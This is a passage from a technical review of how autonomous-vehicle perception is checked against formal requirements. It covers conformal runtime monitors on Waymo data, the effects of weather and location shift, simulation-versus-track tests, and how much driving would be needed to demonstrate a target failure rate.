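| Estimate | 14.2 m | 13.5 m | 11.1 m | 9.3 m | 9.3 m |
| Overestimate | 0.2 m | 1.5 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |

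The rolling monitor needs a margin of 1.5 m to cover every step, although the error at step 2 does not affect the result. A network that directly estimates the smallest clearance as 9.3 m is wrong by only 0.3 m. A longer window is more likely to contain a large error, so the rolling monitor's margin grows with the window. The semantic monitor avoids most of this growth, but its network has a harder task because it must estimate 70 values instead of seven.

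Hoxha and colleagues first compared the monitors in a simulation of a robot crossing a junction while three pedestrians approached. The monitors received overhead images of 64 × 64 pixels, some degraded by fog, noise or compression. The researchers used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing, with an error allowance of 10 percent. The robot nearly always had enough clearance in front, so an ideal monitor would have certified almost every moment.

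| Steps the formula looks back | Rolling: margin | Rolling: certified safe | Semantic: margin | Semantic: certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

For comparison, dividing the error allowance among all the estimates with the union bound gave a margin of 6.68 for 16 steps and certified only 36.2 percent of moments.

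### Recorded traffic from Waymo

The second test used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded tracks of real road users. Hoxha and colleagues trained the monitors on 50,000 scenarios, calibrated them on 1,066 and tested them on 567. Each scenario lasted 8.8 seconds, with ten steps a second.

The monitors received small bird's-eye images that Hoxha and colleagues rendered from the recorded tracks, rather than camera footage, so Waymo's software had already done most of the perception. A pedestrian missing from the recording would also have been missing from the image and from the ground truth used to grade the monitor.

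The certified bounds were correct at more than 90 percent of moments for every formula, as the guarantee requires. The share of moments certified as safe varied far more. The table covers formulas that look back four steps. In it, p_s, p_τ and p_h are three quantities the paper calls safety-critical.

| Requirement | Actually safe | Certified by rolling monitor | Certified by semantic monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
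| Front clearance | 100% | 91.0% | 96.9% |
| Clearance in front, left and right | 100% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| p_s | 96% | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| p_τ | 62% | 16.3% | 32.6% |
| p_h | 40% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| p_s, p_τ and p_h together | 34% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

Both monitors did well on requirements that the traffic almost always met, but they certified almost nothing on the hardest requirement, which the traffic met a third of the time.

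### Unsafe moments certified as safe

A more serious problem is that, for p_s, the semantic monitor certified 31.9 percent of the truly unsafe moments as safe, and the rolling monitor certified 10.4 percent. The 90 percent guarantee still held because it applies to all moments together, and only about 4 percent of them were unsafe. A monitor could certify all of these unsafe moments as safe and still stay within the 10 percent error that the guarantee allows.

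Engineers can avoid this by calibrating separately on the unsafe cases. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, using a monitor that judges whether a planned path would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. The monitor gives a vision-language model the front-camera image with the path drawn on it. They tested two models, Qwen and Cosmos, on 15,321 frames from CARLA simulator scenarios not used for calibration. About one frame in six was unsafe.

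| Calibration | Unsafe paths caught (Qwen / Cosmos) | False alarms on safe paths (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| One threshold for safe and unsafe cases | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

Separate thresholds brought detection close to the 90 percent target, but the monitor then raised an alarm on about half of the safe paths. Calibration can shift errors between misses and false alarms, but only a better model can reduce both.

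### A random moment or a whole episode

The Waymo results above are for a moment picked at random from each scenario, so the guarantee allows far more errors than a passenger might expect. The bound could be wrong at 8 of the 88 steps in every scenario and still be right 91 percent of the time.

Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors for whole episodes. They used the largest error from each calibration episode, so with 90 percent probability the resulting bound holds at every step of a new episode. No monitor certified an unsafe moment with this calibration, but the margins became much larger. For front clearance over four steps, the semantic monitor's margin rose from 0.82 to 6.36, and the share of moments it certified fell from 96.9 to 64.1 percent. For p_τ, the share fell from 32.6 to 4.3 percent.

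The rolling monitor did better on front clearance, certifying 75.4 percent. Its margin was 4.27 regardless of how many past steps the formula covered, because that margin already accounted for the worst step of the whole episode. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor regains the advantage in both tests under this guarantee, but in their results for the simulated junction, its margins are larger than the semantic monitor's.

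Even the stronger guarantee covers only one 8.8-second episode. An hour of driving contains about 409 such episodes, and the guarantee allows a wrong bound in up to 10 percent of them, or about 41.

### Reference images instead of distances

Hoxha and colleagues needed the true value of each quantity in the formula to train and calibrate their monitors. Engineers may have example images of a school bus with its stop arm out or a lane closed by cones, but no suitable quantity to measure. A driving system without an object list also provides no distances or speeds to put in a formula.

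Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) replaces the named quantities with distances between the embeddings of the current image and of reference images. An engineer might supply photographs of closed lanes and require:

`G ( distance to the nearest closed-lane image > ε )`

The threshold ε determines how similar two images must be to count as showing the same thing. In an example from *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, a robot must not grasp an object, so its camera image must stay within a distance of 0.409 from reference images of the object lying free. At four successive steps, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the threshold, so the formula's robustness is about −0.02.

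Conformal prediction can also set this threshold. In each calibration run, engineers find the frames that truly show the reference situation and record the largest of their distances. They sort the recorded distances and choose the threshold as before. A 10 percent allowance means that, in at least 90 percent of new runs, the monitor recognises the situation in every frame where it occurs.

This protects against missing a closed lane but does not limit false alarms. For a condition such as "the crossing is clear", the dangerous error is a false detection, so engineers would have to calibrate on images of occupied crossings instead.

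None of ETL's tests involved a road vehicle. The closest test used a simulated vehicle that moved at constant speed and could only steer, with 40 runs for calibration and 60 for testing. When the vehicle had to reach a goal, conformal calibration raised the share of goal frames that the monitor recognised from 83 to 93 percent, while the share of the monitor's detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 percent. When the vehicle had to avoid an area, the conformal threshold gave almost the same result as the ordinary one.

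Other tests used simulated robot arms and five recordings of real ones. On the recordings, ETL averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections, compared with 0.39 for a vision-language model. ETL identified the correct order of events in four of the five recordings and failed on the other, whose phases looked alike to the network. This could be a serious weakness in traffic, where a bus with its stop arm folded may look almost the same as one with the arm out.

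### When the weather or the place changes

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases and calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Hoxha and colleagues came close to meeting this assumption by drawing their calibration and test scenarios at random from the same part of the dataset. Driving into fog breaks the assumption, because the images that follow all differ from the clear-day calibration images in the same way.

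Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect on real camera images with the detector YOLOv8x. They set its confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20 percent of objects on clear days in the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the misses back within 20 percent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any planner to brake for.

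Separate thresholds also require the car to detect the driving conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to determine the weather from the camera alone, but their estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions.

Driving in a new place can also break the assumption. Hoxha and colleagues suggest correcting the margins for differences in region or weather within the Waymo data. But their calibration and test scenarios came from the same mix of places, so they did not test how well the monitors would work in a new city.

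### Corrections for a shift

If engineers can limit how much the conditions will change, they can enlarge the margin in advance. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, describe such a correction. One of their measures of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between calibration and driving. If it is at most 0.05, an error above the margin can become at most 5 percentage points more likely on the road. To keep a 10 percent allowance, the margin must therefore cover 95 percent of calibration errors:

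`1,067 × 0.95, rounded up  =  1,014`

The margin is now the 1,014th smallest error instead of the 961st. If the change could be 0.10 or more, it could use up the whole 10 percent allowance, and no finite margin would be enough. The night images exceed this limit, because a rise in misses from 20 to 36 percent implies a total variation distance of at least 0.16. A monitor whose errors changed that much could not certify anything with that allowance.

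Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated aircraft and a simulated robot arm. In the aircraft example, the corrected margin achieved the required 80 percent coverage after a small change in the data, while the ordinary margin did not. But engineers often do not know how large the change will be. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* and treat the size of the change as a setting for adjusting the monitor's caution.

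Reweighting the calibration cases can avoid some of this caution. If a tenth of the cases are from night driving but the car now drives half its time at night, each night case should count nine times as much as a day case. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a limit on the coverage lost when the weighted cases still differ from the new ones. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights by comparing training data with a small set of data from the place of use. Neither approach helps if the calibration data contain no night cases.

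If the mix of conditions is unknown, engineers can use the margin for the worst condition. In image-classification tests, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that this approach kept coverage high enough in all 100 mixtures tried but was far more cautious than necessary.

The car could also recalibrate as it drives. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, measure a feature of the current traffic and use a generative model to produce synthetic prediction errors for those conditions. They add a further margin for the generative model's inaccuracy. In ten simulated environments, this kept coverage at the required 90 percent. Each step took less than half a second to compute with up to 1,000 synthetic errors, but the simulated car's steps were an eighth of a second long, so the result does not show that the method can run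 fast enough for use while driving.

Other adaptive methods widen the margin after large errors and narrow it after small ones. Rahaman and colleagues point out that these methods guarantee coverage only on average over time. The methods also need the true value soon after each estimate. That value is soon available when the car predicts where a pedestrian will be in a second, but a monitor that estimates the present distance incorrectly may never receive the true distance.

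### What to do when the verdict is "uncertain"

The monitors of Hoxha and colleagues return only "safe" or "uncertain", so they report every danger they detect as "uncertain". The simplest response is to treat "uncertain" as a warning. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a controller that hands over to a safety override when the worst-case robustness is negative. In a car, the override could apply the brakes.

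How often the car would brake depends on the requirement. On the Waymo data, the semantic monitor was uncertain about front clearance at 3.1 percent of moments, although the clearance was always sufficient. At ten verdicts a second, that averages one needless warning every three seconds. The monitor was uncertain about p_τ two thirds of the time, and about half of those moments were safe. Braking at each of those uncertain moments would make the car almost unusable.

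Engineers could require several uncertain verdicts in a row before the car brakes, but the car would travel farther in the meantime, as it does while confirming a detected object over several frames. A milder response, such as easing off the accelerator, disrupts the drive less when the warning is false and gives the monitor time to check more images. Marques and colleagues suggest a separate recovery policy for cases where their monitor cannot rule out either "safe" or "unsafe". These cases made up 34 to 38 percent of all frames.

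The car can also try to resolve the uncertainty. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) presents a method for choosing what to observe next, within a limited budget, so that a monitor can better predict whether the system will violate its specification. A car beside a parked van might creep forward until its sensors cover the hidden strip of road. It could also ask a remote assistant, as the Waymo car in Austin did, though frequent questions would require many assistants and leave each less time to answer.

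Each of these responses changes how the car drives. A car that slows down whenever its monitor is uncertain will meet situations that are rare in recordings of cars without a monitor, and other drivers will react to it differently. Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work any shifts caused by these reactions.

Engineers can also reduce the number of uncertain verdicts by allowing more errors. If they allow 20 percent, the margin for 1,066 cases falls from the 961st to the 854th smallest error. The monitor then certifies more of the safe moments, but also more of the unsafe ones.

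## What has been tested on real data and real vehicles?

When Hoxha and colleagues tested their monitors on recorded Waymo traffic, no car slowed down in response to an "uncertain" verdict. Most published tests of perception requirements leave out something of this kind. The evidence comes in four grades:

- In a simulation, software generates the scene and the sensor data. Engineers know the ground truth exactly and the simulated car can react, but it meets only situations that the simulator can produce.
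- Recorded road data come from real sensors in real traffic. The recording cannot react, so if the tested software would have braked, the next frame still shows what the original car did.
- In a physical test, a real vehicle or robot moves through a laboratory, a test track or public roads for a limited time.
- A deployed fleet carries passengers every day and encounters rare events, but usually nobody knows the exact true scene.

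A higher grade is not always better evidence for a given claim. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. They point out that recorded images can support a claim about perception, but a claim about driving also needs evidence of how commands, motion and later observations affect each other. Similarly, a laboratory flight that gets all its positions from a motion-capture system provides less evidence about cameras than recorded road images do.

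| Approach | Strongest published test | Grade | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a network's response to images | Audi's steering network, with data from one stretch of motorway | Recorded data | Pedestrians, other roads, closed-loop driving |
| Minimum detection range | Track tests required by UN Regulation No. 157 | Physical | How often recognition must succeed, rare events |
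| Rules inferred from context | A four-legged robot in a laboratory | Physical | Road speeds, traffic, bad weather |
| Consistency logics | Detections and labels from KITTI and nuScenes | Recorded data | Closed-loop driving, a count of confirmed errors |
| Perception contracts | A quadcopter landing in a laboratory | Physical | Roads, weather, other traffic |
| Confusion matrices with Markov chains | A lidar detector on nuScenes | Recorded data | Closed-loop driving, errors that last for many frames |
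| Planning with chance constraints | Simulated cars and drones | Simulation | Errors of real perception software |
| Robustness ranges learned from data | Model ships in a small test area | Physical | Cameras and radar, full-size vehicles |
| Monitoring of probabilistic temporal logic | A two-hour drive on public roads | Physical | Comparison with the true scene |
| Fault tests of sensor fusion | FADE's faults on a vehicle running Apollo | Physical | Faults that damage sensors or that the simulator missed |
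| Conformal monitors for many formulas | Recorded Waymo tracks | Recorded data | Raw sensor input, closed-loop driving |

None of these tests took place in a deployed fleet, and only three of the six physical ones involved a road vehicle.

### From 1,294 simulations to 23 track runs

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how well simulation predicts what a real car does. Their car, a Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo software, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road at 1 m/s, hesitated and walked on. Three numbers varied: when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The safety requirement was a temporal-logic formula:

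`G ( distance between car and pedestrian > 2.5 m )`

A search program ran 1,294 combinations of these numbers in a simulated copy of a test site in Concord, California, and calculated the robustness of the formula each time. About 2 percent of the combinations violated it. Fremont and colleagues then chose seven combinations to test at the real site and ran most of the seven several times. In these tests, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform.

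| Result in simulation | Combinations | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe combinations | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulation therefore matched the track outcome in 62.5 percent of the runs it classed as unsafe and 93.3 percent of those it classed as safe. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few runs. Even if all runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 percent and 68 to 99.8 percent.

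Even with the 93.3 percent figure, simulation could also have missed many dangerous combinations, because it classed nearly all combinations as safe. If one in 15 of those 1,268 combinations were really unsafe, simulation would have missed about 85 dangerous combinations and correctly identified only about 16. The true number of misses is probably lower, since two thirds of the "safe" track runs used combinations chosen for being close to unsafe ones. But five runs of clearly safe combinations are too few to establish how much lower.

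The track runs also showed a weakness in the formula. It measures distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m from the front bumper but only 0.95 m from the side. A pedestrian 2.5 m from the centre is therefore 0.4 m from the car if in front of it, but about 1.5 m from the car if beside it. In the one collision, the minimum measured distance was 2.06 m. Two runs without a collision had smaller minimum distances, 1.58 and 1.94 m, so the collision run received a better robustness value than either of them.

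Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe runs to find the likely causes. They attributed the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which the car alternated between giving way and going first. A perfect perception system would probably have prevented only one of the six.

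To measure the gap between simulation and reality, Fremont and colleagues took the timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated paths had roughly the right shape, but their largest deviations from the real ones averaged 5 to 11 on a scale where one metre counts the same as one second. Even repeats of the same simulation differed from each other by 1 to 4 on this scale. They conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car from simulation alone.

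Track tests are slow, too. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. Running all 1,294 combinations once, for one junction and one pedestrian, would take them about five working weeks.

Later research has focused more on how realistic simulated sensor data are than on whether simulated and real cars have the same accidents. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor or perception results and 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Making simulated images more realistic does not guarantee that the car will brake at the same moment in simulation as on the road.

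### Road and hardware tests from 2026

*SENTIL* reports the two-hour drive in the first table, in which an autonomous vehicle covered 87 km of city streets and highways. Its monitoring program ran on a 55-dollar Raspberry Pi computer in the boot. The program checked 60 formulas 85 times a second, on subjects such as lane keeping, following distance and the probability of a collision. Each round of checks had to finish within 11.76 milliseconds, and none took longer than 11.09.

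This is good evidence that a car can check such formulas while driving. The monitor reported 23 violations, about one every five minutes. In three of them, the calculated probability of avoiding a collision fell below the required level while the vehicle was merging into dense traffic. But the published results don't compare these violations with the true scene, so they don't show how many were real or how many others the monitor missed. Like PerceMon, the monitor relied on the vehicle's own object detections.

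*SENTIL* fits a model of sensor noise to earlier pairs of true and measured values, then computes its probabilities by evaluating each formula on many randomly disturbed copies of the current reading. If the pairs came from clear days, the probabilities may be wrong in rain.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) reports another vehicle test, which used redundant perception. Several neural networks run side by side, each producing its own object list. A monitor compares the lists and excludes any network whose list differs too much from the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program that groups lidar points and classifies the groups by size and shape, for example treating a cylinder as a pedestrian.

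Aslam and colleagues implemented both monitors on a vehicle and consider them effective in practice. Neither monitor needs labels while the car is driving, an advantage over methods that need to know the true scene. But comparing the lists cannot reveal a pedestrian whom every network misses.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested a requirement much like a minimum detection range. Several networks estimate the probability that an object is present, and their average estimate must exceed 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance, 25.55 m on a dry road. Most of the tests were simulations. A limited set of runs with a physical vehicle confirmed that perception became worse, as expected from the simulations, but these runs are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

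Hardware tests can also contradict simulation results. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report on an international workshop, describes a robot arm for capturing space debris. Its developers wrote 20 formal requirements, including one for choosing the best point to grip, and checked them in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that the system appeared to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the real hardware.

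### Missing labels and private requirements

The human labels used to test a detector can have larger errors than the requirement allows. BMW's example requirement allows a position error of 1 m along the road, but some labeled boxes in public datasets were up to 2.5 m out of place. On those boxes, the test would fail a detector that reported the correct position and pass one that had learned to copy the label errors.

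The amount of data makes careful labelling harder still. Aslam and colleagues cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take 6.62 billion km of testing. The sensors in one of their projects produce about 33 GB per kilometre, so a test of that length would generate about 220 million terabytes. Engineers can label only a small selection of this data, and any selection method may miss unexpected errors.

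Outsiders also cannot check requirements that companies keep confidential, and the engineers Habibullah and colleagues interviewed could not disclose their companies' perception targets. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes a "robot monitor" at Zoox, a driverless-taxi company. The monitor is intended to assess the health of the whole vehicle, detect faults and coordinate redundant subsystems. An outsider would need its thresholds, false-alarm rate and number of missed faults to judge it.

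### Thirty million hours without a failure

Suppose a perception system may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours, the target that Berk and colleagues used for sensor fusion. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in a test of T hours is:

`P(no failures) = e^(−rate × T)`

To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the target, engineers need a test so long that a system exactly at the target would have only a 5 percent chance of passing it:

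`T = −ln(0.05) / rate = 3.0 / 0.0000001 = 30 million hours`

(Berk and colleagues' 19.2 million hours for fully dependent sensors is lower because their Bayesian method also uses a prior assumption about the rate.)

A single car driving day and night would need more than 3,400 years to complete the required test. A fleet of 4,488 vehicles, the size of Waymo's in November 2026, would need about 22 months if each vehicle drove ten hours a day. If one failure occurred during the test, the required length would grow to about 47 million hours. A software update can also make the earlier hours less relevant, because the new version may fail in situations that the old one handled.

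Testing a perception requirement also means noticing each failure. A collision is hard to overlook, but a pedestrian missing from the object list usually leaves no trace if the car does not hit anyone. At ten object lists a second, 30 million hours produce about a trillion lists to compare with the truth. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate 1.5 trillion labelled images, which is the same order of magnitude.

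Counting milder errors or proving part of the argument mathematically would take less driving but more assumptions.

### What 270 million driverless miles show

Deployed fleets now provide evidence on a larger scale than any research project can. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

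This is strong evidence about the safety of the whole car in the places and conditions where Waymo operates. It covers real weather and pedestrians, and the interactions between perception, planning and braking. Any perception errors there do not cause injuries often enough to cancel out the car's advantages over human drivers.

Waymo's 270 million miles (about 435 million km) are also approaching the distance needed to assess rarer outcomes. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, demonstrating a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. But Waymo changed its software over those miles, so no single version drove the whole distance. At an assumed average of 20 mph, the total is 13.5 million hours, less than half of what is needed to demonstrate the target of one failure in 10 million hours.

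The crash rate cannot show whether perception met a particular requirement, because very different error rates can lead to the same number of crashes:

`crashes from perception errors = number of errors × share of errors that cause a crash`

Suppose one car makes 1,000 serious perception errors per million miles, and one in 10,000 of those errors causes an injury crash. Another car makes only 10, but one in 100 causes an injury crash. Both cars have 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. The first car's errors may cause crashes less often because it drives more slowly or has a planner that tolerates errors better.

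Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. In 2025, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without any collisions that Waymo knew of, but a child could have been crossing in any of those cases. Under a requirement to stay stopped for the bus, each pass is a violation, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Fleet data could support a perception requirement if companies also examined what the software perceived, as investigators did for the Tempe crash. A company could do this for a random sample of ordinary drives, have people label the true scene, and publish the software's error rates by distance, weather and type of road user.

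### What the surveys found

Research using formal methods on autonomous vehicles and robots has focused more on their decisions and movements than on their perception. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Model checking, in which an algorithm searches the possible states of a model for violations, was used in 130 of them. Only six were about formal specification alone, and only 31 applied a formal method to a learned component such as a neural network, although that number has risen since 2018.

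Most papers expressed their requirements in temporal logic. Ordinary temporal logic appeared in 90 papers and probabilistic versions in 21. These figures cover aircraft, ships and other robots as well as cars, and they count publications rather than successful applications.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined the assumptions behind published guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. They found 423 assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and sorted them into overlapping categories. About 54 percent of the category labels concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Safety guarantees relied on perception assumptions less often than performance guarantees did, although perception errors can directly cause accidents.

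Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin acknowledge that their broad category for abstract models may include some assumptions about perception, and that researchers may have omitted others because of page limits. An engineer who wants to use a published guarantee still needs these assumptions in writing. Their survey recommends stating limits on sensor noise, delays and missing data, along with minimum detection rates for important classes, and testing how the guarantee changes when these limits are relaxed.

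One paper in the survey states such an assumption precisely. Its safety guarantee holds if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. With k = 1 and m = 5, for example, a car could check the assumption while driving and slow down as soon as two of the last five measurements failed to arrive. The same check would be much harder for wrong measurements, because the car generally can't tell that a measurement is wrong.

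Publications from 2026 describe the same gaps. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and notes that formal methods research often lacks detailed industry-scale examples.

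Open-source driving software makes larger examples possible, but so far they are easier to complete for control than for perception. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) uses a computer proof assistant to prove that a simplified model of Autoware's steering and speed controller stays close to its planned path. It then checks in simulation whether the real controller software behaves as the model assumes, and reports that the software came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target points. The controller's task has an exact definition because the planner supplies the points that the car should reach, whereas perception has no such list of correct answers.
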